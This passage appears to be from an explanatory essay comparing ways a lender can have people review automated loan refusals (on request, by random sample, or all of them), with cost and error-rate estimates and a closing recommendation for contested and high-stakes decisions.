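Review on request takes the least time to correct individual mistakes, at 2.5 hours for each one found, compared with 10 hours when the lender reviews every refusal. It takes less time because people who know their own circumstances do much of the searching. But it misses 1,500 wrong refusals, and the people affected may be those with the least time, confidence or knowledge of the system. If everyone who was refused were equally likely to contest the decision, review on request would also take 10 hours per mistake.

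Reviewing a random sample corrects few cases directly, but it is the only cheap option that lets the lender measure the error rate. If reviewers find 50 mistakes among 1,000 refusals, the lender can estimate that 5% of all its refusals are wrong, to within about 1.4 percentage points. The lender can also look for patterns. If 20 of the 50 mistakes involve a stranger's entry in a credit file, about 1,000 refusals overall probably have the same problem, and the lender can search all its files for names and addresses that don't match.

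Reviewing every refusal is the only option that doesn't depend on who complains or which cases are sampled. The risk is that an organisation will promise it but not fund the reviewers' time it needs. If the lender spread the 2,500 hours over all its refusals, each would get three minutes. If it spread them over every decision, each would get nine seconds, which is enough time to confirm the decision but not to read a bureau's entry.

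Cost is a poor reason not to have a person review serious decisions when there are few of them. Uber reported 126 deactivations for low ratings in 2021, and reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken 63 hours. Suspensions for suspected fraud may be far more numerous and sometimes can't wait, but a company can suspend the worker first, have someone review the case within a day, and pay for the lost time if the suspicion was wrong.

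The number of challenges may also grow. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in July 2026 that complaints driven partly by AI were stretching regulators. If software helped half of the refused applicants contest their refusals, rather than a tenth, the lender would need 12,500 hours. It could save many of those hours by sending letters that show people whether they have a case, and by correcting a repeated error for everyone after the first few successful appeals.

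A lender would do best to review every contested refusal properly, along with a random sample of the uncontested ones. If a decision would cut off someone's income, housing or medical care, the review should come before it takes effect whenever the case can wait. Someone independent should also check some of the reviews. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that gaps between UK regulators will leave some people without redress. An organisation's own review may be the only one those people get.
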